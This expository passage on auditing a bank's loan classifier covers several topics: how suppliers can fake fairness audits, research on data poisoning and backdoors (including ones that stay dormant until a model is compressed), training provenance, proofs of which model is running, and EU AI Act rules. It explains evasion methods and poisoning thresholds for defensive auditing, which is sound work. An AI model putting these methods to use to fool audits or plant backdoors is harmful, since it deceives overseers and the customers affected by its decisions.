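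If the bank's canaries are applications that real customers have already made, a supplier that keeps its logs can look them up and repeat the old answers, which puts *q* close to zero. The auditor could disguise the applications by changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the house number. But if the decision then changed, the supplier could say that the classifier had reacted to the new house number, and that might be true.

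### What the auditor already knows about the task

An auditor with no canaries can still check whether the answers as a whole are believable. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) call the set of models that an auditor can reasonably expect to see the auditor's "prior". The auditor can build this prior from a labelled dataset, such as past loans with a record of who repaid. The auditor then expects any honest classifier to disagree with the labels on no more than a certain share of cases, and treats a provider whose answers disagree more often as dishonest.

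This doesn't work with a public dataset, because the supplier can calculate the same threshold and choose answers that are both fair and accurate enough. Such answers must exist, because otherwise the auditor would have known before the audit that no believable classifier was fair. The proof applies to any prior the supplier knows, whether or not it comes from a dataset.

If the dataset is private, the provider has to guess, and its best strategy is to change as few of the classifier's real answers as it can to make the whole set look fair. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that the provider's chance of being caught depends on how far the true labels are from the nearest set of fair answers, compared with the auditor's threshold. The auditor always catches the provider when that distance equals the threshold and never does when it is zero.

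For example, suppose men and women in the auditor's private records repaid equally often. A provider who falsifies answers to make approval rates equal then needn't disagree with the records any more than before, and may even look more accurate. If repayment rates differ, equal approval rates require some disagreement with the records, and the false answers may push total disagreement over the threshold. A private dataset therefore helps most when the groups' true outcomes differ and honest models make few errors.

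The calculation assumes that an honest provider always stays within the threshold, but a provider that had openly decided to approve men and women at equal rates would also give answers that differ from the records. An auditor who set a tight threshold might therefore accuse it of lying.

In experiments, the researchers took methods designed to make unfair models fairer and applied them only to the answers the auditor would see. They used celebrity photographs, with gender as the protected attribute, and US census employment data, with race as the protected attribute. The platform could hide a difference of 10 to 20 percentage points between the groups.

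They then set the threshold at the error rate of the best model they could train, and increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 samples. The amount of unfairness the platform could hide fell to zero in only one of the four settings, where the model judged whether a person in a photograph was smiling. This task is easy, so honest models make few errors, and a platform can give few false answers before it exceeds the threshold. In the other three settings, the platform could still hide some unfairness at every audit size. Predicting whether a borrower will repay is probably closer in difficulty to the employment task than to recognising a smile, so the bank's auditor shouldn't expect private loan records to rule out hidden unfairness.

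### Comparing the auditor's answers with the customers'

The researchers who exposed Volkswagen compared the official test with a second source, the cars on the road. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues generalize this method in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023). They first show that an auditor who has only the audit interface can't detect any manipulation that meets the fairness threshold, because the false answers look just like those of a fair model. The auditor therefore needs a source that the provider can't tamper with, such as the public interface that ordinary users see. Researchers who compared these two interfaces for TikTok during the 2024 European elections found significant discrepancies, although software faults can also cause discrepancies.

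The sources rarely match perfectly. An audit interface for a hiring tool might have a field for gender, while the public one only accepts a CV, so the auditor has to guess gender from the first name. Some guesses will be wrong, which makes some answers seem inconsistent even if the provider is honest. The auditor works out how many inconsistencies wrong guesses would produce and accuses the provider only if there are significantly more.

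In a simulation with census data, the guesses were right 94.2% of the time, and the provider falsified answers at a rate of 32%, just enough to appear fair. The auditor used 127 of its 750 queries for the comparison and detected the manipulation with 70% probability. That figure is hard to interpret because, by the paper's formula, an honest provider would produce inconsistencies in about 6% of comparisons and the dishonest one in about 34%, and 127 comparisons should almost always be enough to tell the two apart.

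The paper also proves that the method fails if the provider helps estimate how reliable the guesses are. A provider that expects 34% of comparisons to be inconsistent can claim that the guesses are wrong 34% of the time. The auditor should take that estimate from a census or another independent source.

### Hiding which questions count

An auditor who can't disguise the questions may still be able to hide which of them matter. Godinot and colleagues published a method for this in August 2026. In their oblivious audit, the supplier answers many more questions than the auditor will use and never learns which ones the auditor looked at. For the bank, it would go as follows:

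1. The auditor and the supplier agree on a large candidate set, say 2,000 applications.
2. The supplier runs the classifier on all of them and stores the answers. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest, a short code that commits it to these answers without revealing them.
3. The auditor picks 400 of the applications at random, adds some canaries, and retrieves the stored answers to these questions only.
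4. The auditor calculates the parity gap and checks the canaries.

The third step uses private information retrieval, which lets someone look up an item in a database without the database's owner learning which one. In its simplest form, the auditor sends an encrypted list of numbers, with a one at the position of the wanted answer and zeros everywhere else. The supplier multiplies each stored answer by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results, without decrypting anything. Multiplying by zero removes the other answers, so the total is an encrypted copy of the one the auditor wanted. Because the supplier processes every answer the same way, it doesn't learn which one that was. The auditor can also check the reply against the digest, so the supplier can't change its answers partway through.

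The cryptography adds little time or traffic when the database is small. A 128 KiB database holds about a million yes-or-no answers, and retrieving one took about a millisecond and 8 KiB of traffic, so retrieving 400 would take less than half a second. With an 8 GiB database, each retrieval took 3.6 seconds. These times leave out the preparation, and the supplier also has to answer the whole candidate set. That takes almost no computation for a loan classifier, but it could take a lot for a language model that reads long letters. The auditor sees no more of the supplier's answers than in an ordinary audit of the same size, which should make it easier for a supplier with trade secrets to agree.

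### How much harder cheating becomes

The supplier now has to make the whole candidate set look fair, and with a margin, because a random selection from it may show a larger gap than the set itself. Suppose the smaller group has *N*_min members in the candidate set and *n*_min in the auditor's selection, and the gap across the candidate set is *d*. Godinot and colleagues prove that the supplier can pass with probability at least 1 − δ if it falsifies

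(|*d*| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / *n*_min)) × *N*_min

answers, rounded up. This number is enough for the supplier, but it isn't a strict minimum. The square root is the safety margin. For a 95% chance of passing with 200 men and 200 women in the selection, the margin is about 0.21.

With a tolerance of 0.05, the supplier can't achieve that margin, because it would have to push the gap below zero. It can at most remove the gap of 0.06, which takes 0.06 × 1,000 = 60 false answers if half of the 2,000 candidates are women. This is 3% of the candidate set, compared with 0.5% for the two false answers in the ordinary audit. With 100 canaries that the supplier can't recognise, its chance of being caught rises from 39% to about 95%.

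Passing isn't certain either. If approval rates are near one half, a random sample of 400 applications from a set with no gap will show a gap of more than 0.05 about a quarter of the time. An honest and fair supplier would run the same risk, so an auditor who wants a tolerance this small needs a larger sample. Sampling error would also let a supplier with a gap of 0.06 who falsifies nothing pass about 40% of the time.

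Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for three datasets, assuming a provider that wants to hide half of its unfairness. The table gives their figures for 50 canaries, which match a *q* of 0.8.

| Data and protected attribute | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card clients, gender | 38 | 152 | 20.2% | 36.4% |
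| Credit card clients, education | 27 | 107 | 14.8% | 27.2% |
| Credit card clients, marriage | 14 | 56 | 8.0% | 15.3% |
| Credit card clients, age | 34 | 134 | 18.3% | 32.9% |
| Criminal reoffending, gender | 20 | 79 | 44.0% | 68.4% |
| Criminal reoffending, race | 39 | 156 | 67.9% | 90.0% |
| Hateful posts, language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The number of false answers roughly quadruples, but the chance of detection at most doubles. Detection depends on the share of answers that are false, which only doubled because the candidate sets were twice as large as the audit sets. With an even larger candidate set, the provider would have to falsify more answers, but the share would not rise.

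Even the doubling depends on how sure the provider wants to be of passing. The tolerance in these calculations is half the original gap. In the ordinary audit, the provider removes only the half above the tolerance, but in the oblivious audit it removes the whole gap to improve its chances. If it accepted roughly even odds of passing the oblivious audit, it could remove half the gap there too and would give the same share of false answers as in the ordinary audit. The main benefit of the oblivious audit is therefore that a cheating provider can no longer be sure of passing, which may be enough to deter a supplier with a valuable contract to lose.

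The last row shows that small groups are weakly protected. Only about 8% of the posts belonged to the smaller language group, so a few dozen false answers among 36,450 were enough to remove the gap. Godinot and colleagues recommend large, representative candidate sets and selections with enough members of each group.

### What an oblivious audit can't catch

The digest prevents the supplier from changing its answers later, but it doesn't show that they were true. A supplier could keep a second, fairer classifier and use it to answer the entire candidate set. All the cryptographic checks would succeed, and the auditor would have measured the fairness of a classifier that no customer uses. Canaries can expose this if their true answers come from the customers' side, because the two classifiers must disagree on some applications. Otherwise, the auditor needs separate proof that the audited model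 is the one in use.

The supplier also knows every application in the candidate set and may have helped choose them. It could treat those applications fairly and all others as before. Godinot and colleagues would prefer a method in which the supplier runs its model on encrypted questions, which would remove the need for an agreed candidate set, but they consider this too slow and restrictive for now.

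Nor does a passed audit limit what the supplier does afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how unfair a company can become if it replaces its model after the audit and keeps only the audited answers the same. Let *W* be the number of people whose decisions it could reverse to widen the gap, meaning the refused members of the favoured group and the approved members of the other. If the auditor has checked *B* people and the larger group has *s* members, the company can widen the gap by at least

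(*W* − *B*) / *s*.

Suppose the bank has 5,000 male and 5,000 female applicants and the classifier approves half of each. Then *W* is 5,000. After an audit of 400 people, the supplier could widen the gap from 0 to 0.92, even if the auditor had chosen those 400 as well as possible. To do so, it would approve nearly all the men and refuse nearly all the women, except those in the audit. This is a worst case because it assumes the supplier can use any model. The bank would presumably notice such a change. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with ordinary models, the gap widened by less than the formula gives. Repeating the audit with new applications would make such a change riskier for the supplier.

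An auditor might also help the supplier. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) considers organisations such as hospitals or employers that each test a language model on their own confidential records and share only the totals. In one simulation with 20 honest auditors, the true fairness gap was about −0.23. Adding two auditors who invented their totals made the model appear fair.

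As a defence, the researchers have the auditors report in rounds and give less weight to any whose figures don't fit their own earlier reports. Dishonest auditors have to keep adjusting their figures to cancel out everyone else's, while honest ones keep drawing from the same records. In the researchers' tests, no model with a moderate or large gap passed as fair, even when 49% of the auditors were dishonest. But the method assumes that the provider can't tell the auditors' queries from ordinary ones, so it doesn't protect against a provider that can.

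## Evidence of how the model was built and which model is running

An auditor who has measured a classifier's fairness still needs proof that the same classifier is making decisions about customers. The auditor also can't rule out a backdoor by examining the classifier, because some backdoors escape both testing and inspection. But somebody has to insert a backdoor, by adding records to the training data, tampering with the random numbers used in training, departing from the agreed training method or editing the finished file. An auditor who can show that nobody did any of these things can rule out a backdoor without finding its trigger.

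Provenance is the record of where a model's data, code and weights came from and what people did to them. It has to cover every step from the training data to the service customers use, because an attacker needs only one unchecked step.

### Training data

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, measured how many poisoned documents an attacker needs. The researchers, from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by random words, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

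Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

This makes sampling a training set nearly useless against a careful attacker. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean ones were about as long, the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model would make about 155 million documents. When *k* of *N* documents are poisoned, an auditor has to read about

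3*N*/*k*

random documents for a 95% chance of including a poisoned one. Here that means about 1.9 million documents. For the smallest model, trained on 12 billion tokens, it means about 86,000. The auditor's work grows with the data set, while the attacker's stays the same. In the secret-loyalty study, 100 random conversations were enough because at least 3% of the training set was poisoned. A sample of 100 from this data set would include a poisoned document about once in 6,000 audits.

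An auditor with the complete data set can scan it by computer, but has to know what to look for. A planted backdoor may not last, however. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor, but they didn't test whether their backdoors survive the safety training that developers usually add.

Some training data can pass on a behaviour without containing any example of it. In distillation, a supplier trains a model to imitate another model's outputs. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, removed a company's name from what the imitating model was trained to predict. The imitating model's probability of producing the name still rose to 0.40 on average, an increase of about 2,500 times. A tendency to agree with users' false statements also passed from one model to the other, and four kinds of audit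 missed it. For hidden behaviours like this tendency, Madl recommends controlling the training process instead of relying on checks of the finished model. An auditor should therefore ask which model generated the data and what is known about that model's history.

### Random numbers

A supplier can also plant a backdoor without tampering with the data or the method, by manipulating the random numbers used in training. To prevent this, the training program can calculate all its random numbers from a seed, a short starting value that the auditor supplies. If the supplier chose the seed alone, it could try many and keep the one that suited it best. Before the auditor supplies the seed, the supplier should fix the program and the data by publishing their hashes. (A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice nobody can find a different file with the same code.)

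The auditor must also be able to recalculate the random numbers. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *OPEN-1B* that an ordinary processor, an Nvidia chip and an Apple chip each produce a different sequence from the same seed. Their generator calculates each number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so every machine gets the same result. The seed also fixes the order of the training data.

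### The training run

The most direct way to check a training run is to repeat it, but computers round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digit. Different chips add long sums in different orders, and over thousands of training steps these small differences produce different weights. An auditor who got different weights couldn't tell whether the supplier had cheated.

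Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn trained OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens, fixing the order of every calculation. They published the data, a hash for each training step and a saved copy of the model every 100 steps. Anyone can repeat a step on an ordinary computer and check that the result matches to the last bit. Training this way cost about five times as much as optimised ordinary training.

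The run had about 85,000 steps. Suppose the supplier of such a model had secretly added 250 poisoned documents, each in a different step. Reading the published data wouldn't reveal them, because the supplier would have left them out. But an auditor who repeated ten random blocks of 100 steps would have about a 95% chance of including at least one poisoned step. At the speed Donaghy and colleagues measured on one machine with eight graphics chips, repeating those steps would take about 33 hours.

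The same check would probably miss a direct edit to the weights in a single step, since 1,000 steps are only 1.2% of the run. To rule that out, somebody has to repeat every step. Donaghy and colleagues propose dividing the work among many independent auditors. If the supplier won't show its data to outsiders, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that a data centre trusted by both sides could repeat parts of the run.

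*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a lower-overhead method. A program running alongside the training records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each step, together with a hash of the data, and signs the entry. It also repeats randomly chosen steps during training. For models of up to 2.02 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long with this method. But the program runs on the supplier's machines, and the practical version assumes that the supplier can't forge or alter it. An auditor who suspects the supplier of planting a backdoor may not want to make that assumption.

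A plain log proves less. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes one in which each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash, so nobody can change an old entry without changing every later one. An auditor can verify that the log is intact, but not that the supplier calculated the steps correctly.

A supplier could instead prove each training step cryptographically, without revealing its data or weights. This is still too slow for large models. *VeriLoRA* (2025) reports that proving one fine-tuning step on one example took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion parameters and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion. At the slower rate, 10,000 steps would take about 29 days. Proofs are much faster for a small model, such as a loan classifier. Liu and Sharma cite a system that proves an update to a network with 10 million parameters in under a second, so a supplier could prove 50,000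 updates in less than 14 hours.

### Stored weights

When training ends, the supplier can hash the finished model file and sign the hash with a private key. The signature shows who vouched for the file, and the hash shows whether anyone has changed it since. If a dishonest employee edits a single weight, the hash no longer matches, even if the model's outputs on a million test applications stay the same.

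Checking a stored model against a signed hash takes little compute and is a very strong defence against stealth attacks on that model, provided that the employee can't also replace the signed hash. It doesn't help against edits made before signing, so Snoogle, the dishonest supplier, can sign a backdoored classifier and the signature will be valid.

### Compression and later changes

Developers often compress a finished model by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits and so changes most weights slightly. An attacker can prepare a model so that these changes activate a backdoor that was inactive in the original.

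*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) tested this on image classifiers. At 32 bits per weight, an ordinary backdoor worked 94.9% of the time, while one designed to activate after compression was dormant. Both backdoored models classified about 83% of normal images correctly. After compression to 8 bits, both backdoors worked more than 90% of the time. An auditor who tried the trigger only on the 32-bit file would have missed the dormant backdoor.

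*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) reports that compression alone can bring out harmful behaviour in language models, with no trigger in the prompt. Researchers have tested the great majority of backdoor defences only on full-precision models, according to *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), so audits may easily miss this behaviour.

An attacker could also target the compression program. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) warns that a compromised program can add a backdoor to the compressed file while leaving the original untouched. The bank could then hold a clean, correctly signed original and still run a backdoored copy.

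The auditor should therefore test the compressed file and record its hash. If the compression program always gives the same output for the same input, the auditor can also run a trusted copy of it on the original and compare the two compressed files. Fine-tuning after the audit creates another file, and the old test results don't automatically apply to it.

### Which model answers customers

If the supplier hosts the model, the bank never sees the file that answers its customers. With a simple loan classifier, the bank can rerun some of the previous day's applications on the audited copy and compare the decisions. (A bank that reran all of them would hardly need the supplier's service.)

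Language models are harder to compare because they normally choose their words partly at random. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) turned the randomness off and sent 100 questions to several online services. The services' replies never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models. Differences in hardware and software are a likely cause, so a mismatch doesn't prove that a service has swapped its model.

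Cai and colleagues also tried several less exact comparisons. Asking a model its name usually revealed only its family, and a hidden instruction could make it give another name. Classifiers that recognise a model by its writing style told different models apart about 98% of the time, but did no better than guessing at telling a model from its compressed version. Benchmark scores barely differed either, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scoring 78.17% on one benchmark and its compressed version scoring 77.84%.

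A provider can also send only some requests to a substitute model. When a fifth of the replies came from a compressed model, a statistical comparison of the texts detected it about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) addresses this case with a test that estimates what share of requests goes to a substitute. It covers 16 models from ten families.

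Token probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each possible next token is, give a stronger signal. However, many services don't publish them, and an auditor needs a reference copy of the model to interpret them. Audit manipulation can also defeat any of these comparisons.

With trusted hardware, the bank doesn't have to guess from outputs which model is running. A protected area of the chip hashes the software and weights it loads, then signs the result with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The bank compares the signed hash with the hash of the audited file. Cai and colleagues found that running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on trusted hardware reduced tokens generated per second by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% with one. The first token took 9% to 16% longer to arrive.

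The bank then has to trust the manufacturer instead of the supplier. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists what the bank has to trust, including the manufacturer's keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to attacks that read secrets from physical traces such as timing. The bank must also check the signed hash for every machine that serves its customers, or the supplier could attest one machine and send customers to another.

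### Proofs that a committed model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each output, it then produces a proof that the committed weights give that output for the input. The proof expresses the model's calculations as equations between polynomials, which the verifier checks at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a false calculation will almost certainly fail the check.

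Until recently, such proofs were limited to much smaller models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve in November. Solberg (2026) reports in *Sable* that FlashProve can prove outputs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters, at about 111 tokens per second on one graphics chip. Song reports that proving takes about 71 to 93 times as long as the model needs to process the same text. By default, a proof covers only one output token. The system doesn't check random sampling or detect when the provider has cut a reply short.

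Solberg's own system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including random choices made from an agreed seed. It proved 4,096 tokens of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in 92.5 seconds for about 6.4 cents. For a bank with 1,000 applications of that length a day, each day's proofs would cost about $64 and take about 26 hours on one chip. But Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 would expose a secret model completely, so they suit models whose weights are already public.

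FlashProve and Sable both prove the output of a modified model. Ordinary language models use arithmetic whose rounding varies between machines, so both systems replace it with exact whole-number arithmetic. Sable's version of Qwen had the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The auditor must therefore test the whole-number version, just as they must test a compressed file.

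Suppliers can also prove a test score. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the supplier commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, then proves the score without revealing the weights. The score could be a difference between two groups, such as men and women. This method would stop the supplier from giving false answers in a fairness audit or switching to a fairer model once it sees the questions, but it would not detect a stealth attack. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations took 131 seconds on a text of 512 tokens.

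Proving only random parts of a calculation is cheaper. If a supplier cheats on a share σ of the work, *k* random checks all miss it with probability

(1 − σ)ᵏ.

If σ is one half, the probability that all 105 checks miss is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even if a supplier makes 2⁶⁴ attempts, the most that Song's system allows for, its chance of evading the checks is only about 2⁻⁴¹. But at its default settings, the system accepts a reply even if the supplier has replaced just under half of the tokens. Song designed it to catch suppliers that save money by running a cheaper model. It is much less suited to a bank that fears tampering, because changing one word of a loan letter can turn a refusal into an approval.

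To rely on such proofs, the bank also needs evidence that the committed weights are the ones its auditor examined. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider can commit to weights that fill a large network but compute only what a small one could, and every proof would still be valid.

These are the measured costs of the main methods:

| Method | Largest model measured | Cost |
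|---|---|---|
| Repeatable training (Donaghy and colleagues) | 1.61 billion parameters | About 5 times ordinary training |
| Signed log with random repeats (Liu and Sharma) | 2.02 billion | At most 1.19 times the training time |
| Proof of fine-tuning (*VeriLoRA*) | 13 billion | 249 seconds per step on one example |
| Trusted hardware (Cai and colleagues) | 8 billion | 3% to 16%, depending on load and measure |
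| Proof of a test score (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the main operations |
| Proof of a reply, public weights (Solberg) | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times the computing time |
| Proof of an output, secret weights (Anthropic) | 400.7 billion | About 71 to 93 times the processing time |

The last two rows use different baselines, so they don't show that Sable is the more efficient system. Trusted hardware adds by far the least overhead of the ways to show which model is running, so a bank that trusts the chip's manufacturer has little reason to use proofs instead.

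### What a faithful record leaves unproved

A complete training record shows that the supplier followed the stated process, but it doesn't show that the resulting model is safe. If the declared data set contains poisoned documents, every step will still replay correctly and every hash will match. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't remove biases from a model, though it does let an auditor identify exactly which data could have caused them.

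The auditor also has to examine the process itself, because a supplier could declare a network design that includes a hidden signature check, train the network exactly as promised, and deliver a backdoored model with a completely accurate training record.

Many records will also start too late, because a supplier that fine-tunes a public model can document its own work but usually not how someone else trained the original. The fully repeatable run and the signed logs cover models of about 2 billion parameters or less, and a bank that wants a language model to read letters will probably choose a larger one. For such a model, the auditor may be able to verify the fine-tuning, the stored file and the running service, but will have to take the original training on trust.

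Even a record that starts at the beginning doesn't rule out natural trojans, which a model can learn from honest training on genuine records.

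## What European law and standards ask of a system that may be attacked

The bank could ask its supplier for everything described so far, from adversarial searches to signed training records, but EU law requires the supplier to produce only some of it. Annex III of the AI Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the loan classifier will have to meet the Act's requirements for such systems from December 2027.

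### Article 15

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout its life. Under Article 13, the provider must state in the instructions for use what levels it has tested the system against and which foreseeable circumstances could lower them. The Act doesn't set a numerical threshold for any of the three.

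Article 15 of the EU AI Act distinguishes robustness from cybersecurity by the cause of the problem. Robustness concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, against which a system must be "as resilient as possible". Cybersecurity concerns unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. A typing error that flips a loan decision is therefore a robustness problem, but the same change is a cybersecurity problem if a broker makes it on purpose. Machine-learning researchers would use "robustness" for both.

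Article 15(5) requires the provider to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for five threats. These are data poisoning, model poisoning (which here means manipulating pre-trained components used in training), adversarial examples (also called model evasion), confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". In a confidentiality attack, an outsider extracts information such as training data or the model's parameters. The Act doesn't define "model flaws".

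The list doesn't include audit manipulation or models that behave differently when tested. Elsewhere, the Act sets fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for giving authorities misleading information.

### Who checks

The Act calls the independent organisations that assess high-risk systems "notified bodies". A recital in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that these bodies currently have a role in only one of Annex III's eight areas of use, biometrics.

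The provider of the loan classifier checks its own compliance through a procedure called internal control. It verifies its quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. The documentation must include signed and dated test reports, but outsiders might never read them unless an authority asks for them.

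A notified body can demand much more. It can get full access to the training data, and it can run its own tests if the provider's tests don't satisfy it. If other means fail, it can also examine the trained model and its parameters. Access to training data was among the most useful kinds in the auditing experiments with language models, but the law grants it to the notified body in a procedure that the loan classifier never goes through.

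Even in biometrics, a provider that has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards can choose internal control, so outside checks may become less common as those standards appear. Products that contain AI, such as medical devices, follow the procedure in their own sector's law. Under the Omnibus, manufacturers can still use a procedure based on harmonised standards where that law offers one, and needn't automatically involve a notified body.

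National market surveillance authorities can investigate a system after it goes on sale. They can obtain its documentation and data, and can see its source code if everything else proves insufficient. This is probably the first time an outsider with legal powers might examine the loan classifier.

### How a standard creates a presumption

Providers need something more specific than "appropriate" to work from. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write technical standards for the Act. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists robustness and cybersecurity as separate subjects, so a provider may need two standards to cover everything that researchers would call robustness.

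When a standard is finished, the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard, as the Commission explained to the European Ombudsman. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, systems developed to such standards benefit from a legal presumption of conformity. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers.

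Suppose an authority suspects that the loan classifier has a backdoor. If the provider didn't follow a harmonised standard, it has to explain why its security measures were appropriate. If it did, the system is presumed to comply, and the authority has to start by showing what is wrong. The authority can overturn this presumption, but may have little evidence for doing so if it can't find the backdoor's trigger.

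Standards are voluntary, and the provider can demonstrate compliance in other ways. One is to meet the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, a separate EU law on the security of digital products. Under that Act, a high-risk system that meets these requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but only as far as the declaration made under the Act covers that part. The Omnibus restates this rule.

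### The draft cybersecurity standard

The standard intended for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282, published in draft as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Under the draft, the provider first describes the circumstances in which the system will operate and the assets that need protection. It then identifies vulnerabilities and threats, and decides which risks are relevant and which of those to accept.

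The draft next covers the five threats in Article 15(5) one by one. Each has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling it, so the provider also has to plan for attacks it fails to prevent. For data poisoning, the provider of the loan classifier might restrict who can add loan records (prevent) and look for odd groups of borrowers who all repaid (detect). If it found any, it could stop retraining (respond), then remove the records and train again (resolve). Control means limiting the consequences of an attack over time, for example by having a person review every large loan.

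Another part of the draft covers testing, with clauses on poisoning resistance, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, exploitation of the model or algorithm, and red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker. A further clause covers the events in a system's life that call for testing. The clause on poisoning resistance is less than a page long.

Adversarial testing requires the tester to identify the relevant attacks, design and run the tests, and make assumptions about what the attacker knows. Those assumptions can determine the result. A tester who assumes the attacker is a broker with no inside knowledge will search using queries alone, while one who assumes the attacker is a dishonest employee will also use the weights. Neither tester can simulate an attacker who holds the secret key to a signature backdoor, because neither can forge a signature.

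The draft's testing requirements end with acceptance criteria, which determine whether the results are good enough. CEN-CENELEC says the draft provides "objective criteria" for judging whether a measure achieves its goal. But the clause on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, and the standard covers every kind of high-risk system, so it is unlikely to contain a numerical threshold for each kind.

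Two of the draft's principles loosen the requirements further. Under one, a provider can replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with an alternative if it justifies the choice in the technical documentation. Under the other, the draft "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks".

### What happened after the enquiry

The draft's catalogue entry shows that CEN-CENELEC submitted it on 7 May 2026 for enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies and the public comment. The due date had been in August 2025. In Germany, the enquiry ran until 15 July, according to the German standards body DIN's page on the draft, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

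The standard did not appear in the following months. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated on 21 October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management, had been published and that the rest were still in development. Luxembourg's government standards site, Portail Qualité, also lists prEN 18282 as a draft under development. The catalogue gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date.

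A standard doesn't create a presumption of conformity as soon as it is published. The quality management standard became a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, three months after CEN and CENELEC adopted it, according to Digital Policy Alert. At that pace, a cybersecurity standard published in January 2027 would take effect in April, leaving providers of loan classifiers less than eight months to apply it.

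In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to shorten their procedure. According to the *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, if the outcome of an enquiry is positive, they will skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the standard's next version. An expert who pointed out last summer that the poisoning tests would miss a rare trigger may therefore have to wait until that version for the comment to be addressed.

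Outsiders also find it hard to follow the work. DIN sells the draft from €149.80. On 27 November 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards organisations develop these standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The draft applied to a planted backdoor

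Several of the draft's clauses give a provider a reason to look for a backdoor, although none of the clause headings mentions backdoors. The most obvious are those on detecting data and model poisoning and on testing resistance to poisoning. Adversarial testing is also relevant, because a loan application that secures approval with a slightly altered amount fits the draft's definition of an adversarial example. Whether anyone would find the backdoor depends first on who the provider is.

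If Snoogle, the dishonest supplier, sells the classifier under its own name, it is the provider and carries out the conformity assessment. It can run every test in the draft, leave out its own trigger, and sign the declaration. Article 15(5) fits this case badly because it concerns attacks by unauthorised third parties, and Snoogle is not a third party and considers itself authorised. Its profile-cleaning customers are third parties, and the bank hasn't authorised them, so a regulator could still argue that the classifier breaches Article 15. But the regulator would first need to know about the backdoor, and the assessment relies on Snoogle, which planted it, to report it.

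The bank is then a "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. A deployer must follow the instructions, monitor how the system works and arrange human oversight. The Act doesn't require the bank to search the classifier for backdoors before using it.

**The bank is the provider.** If the bank puts its own name on a classifier that Snoogle trained, the bank has to assess it and has strong reason to want an accurate result. Article 25 requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. The bank can use this requirement to ask for the training data, the random seed and the weights.

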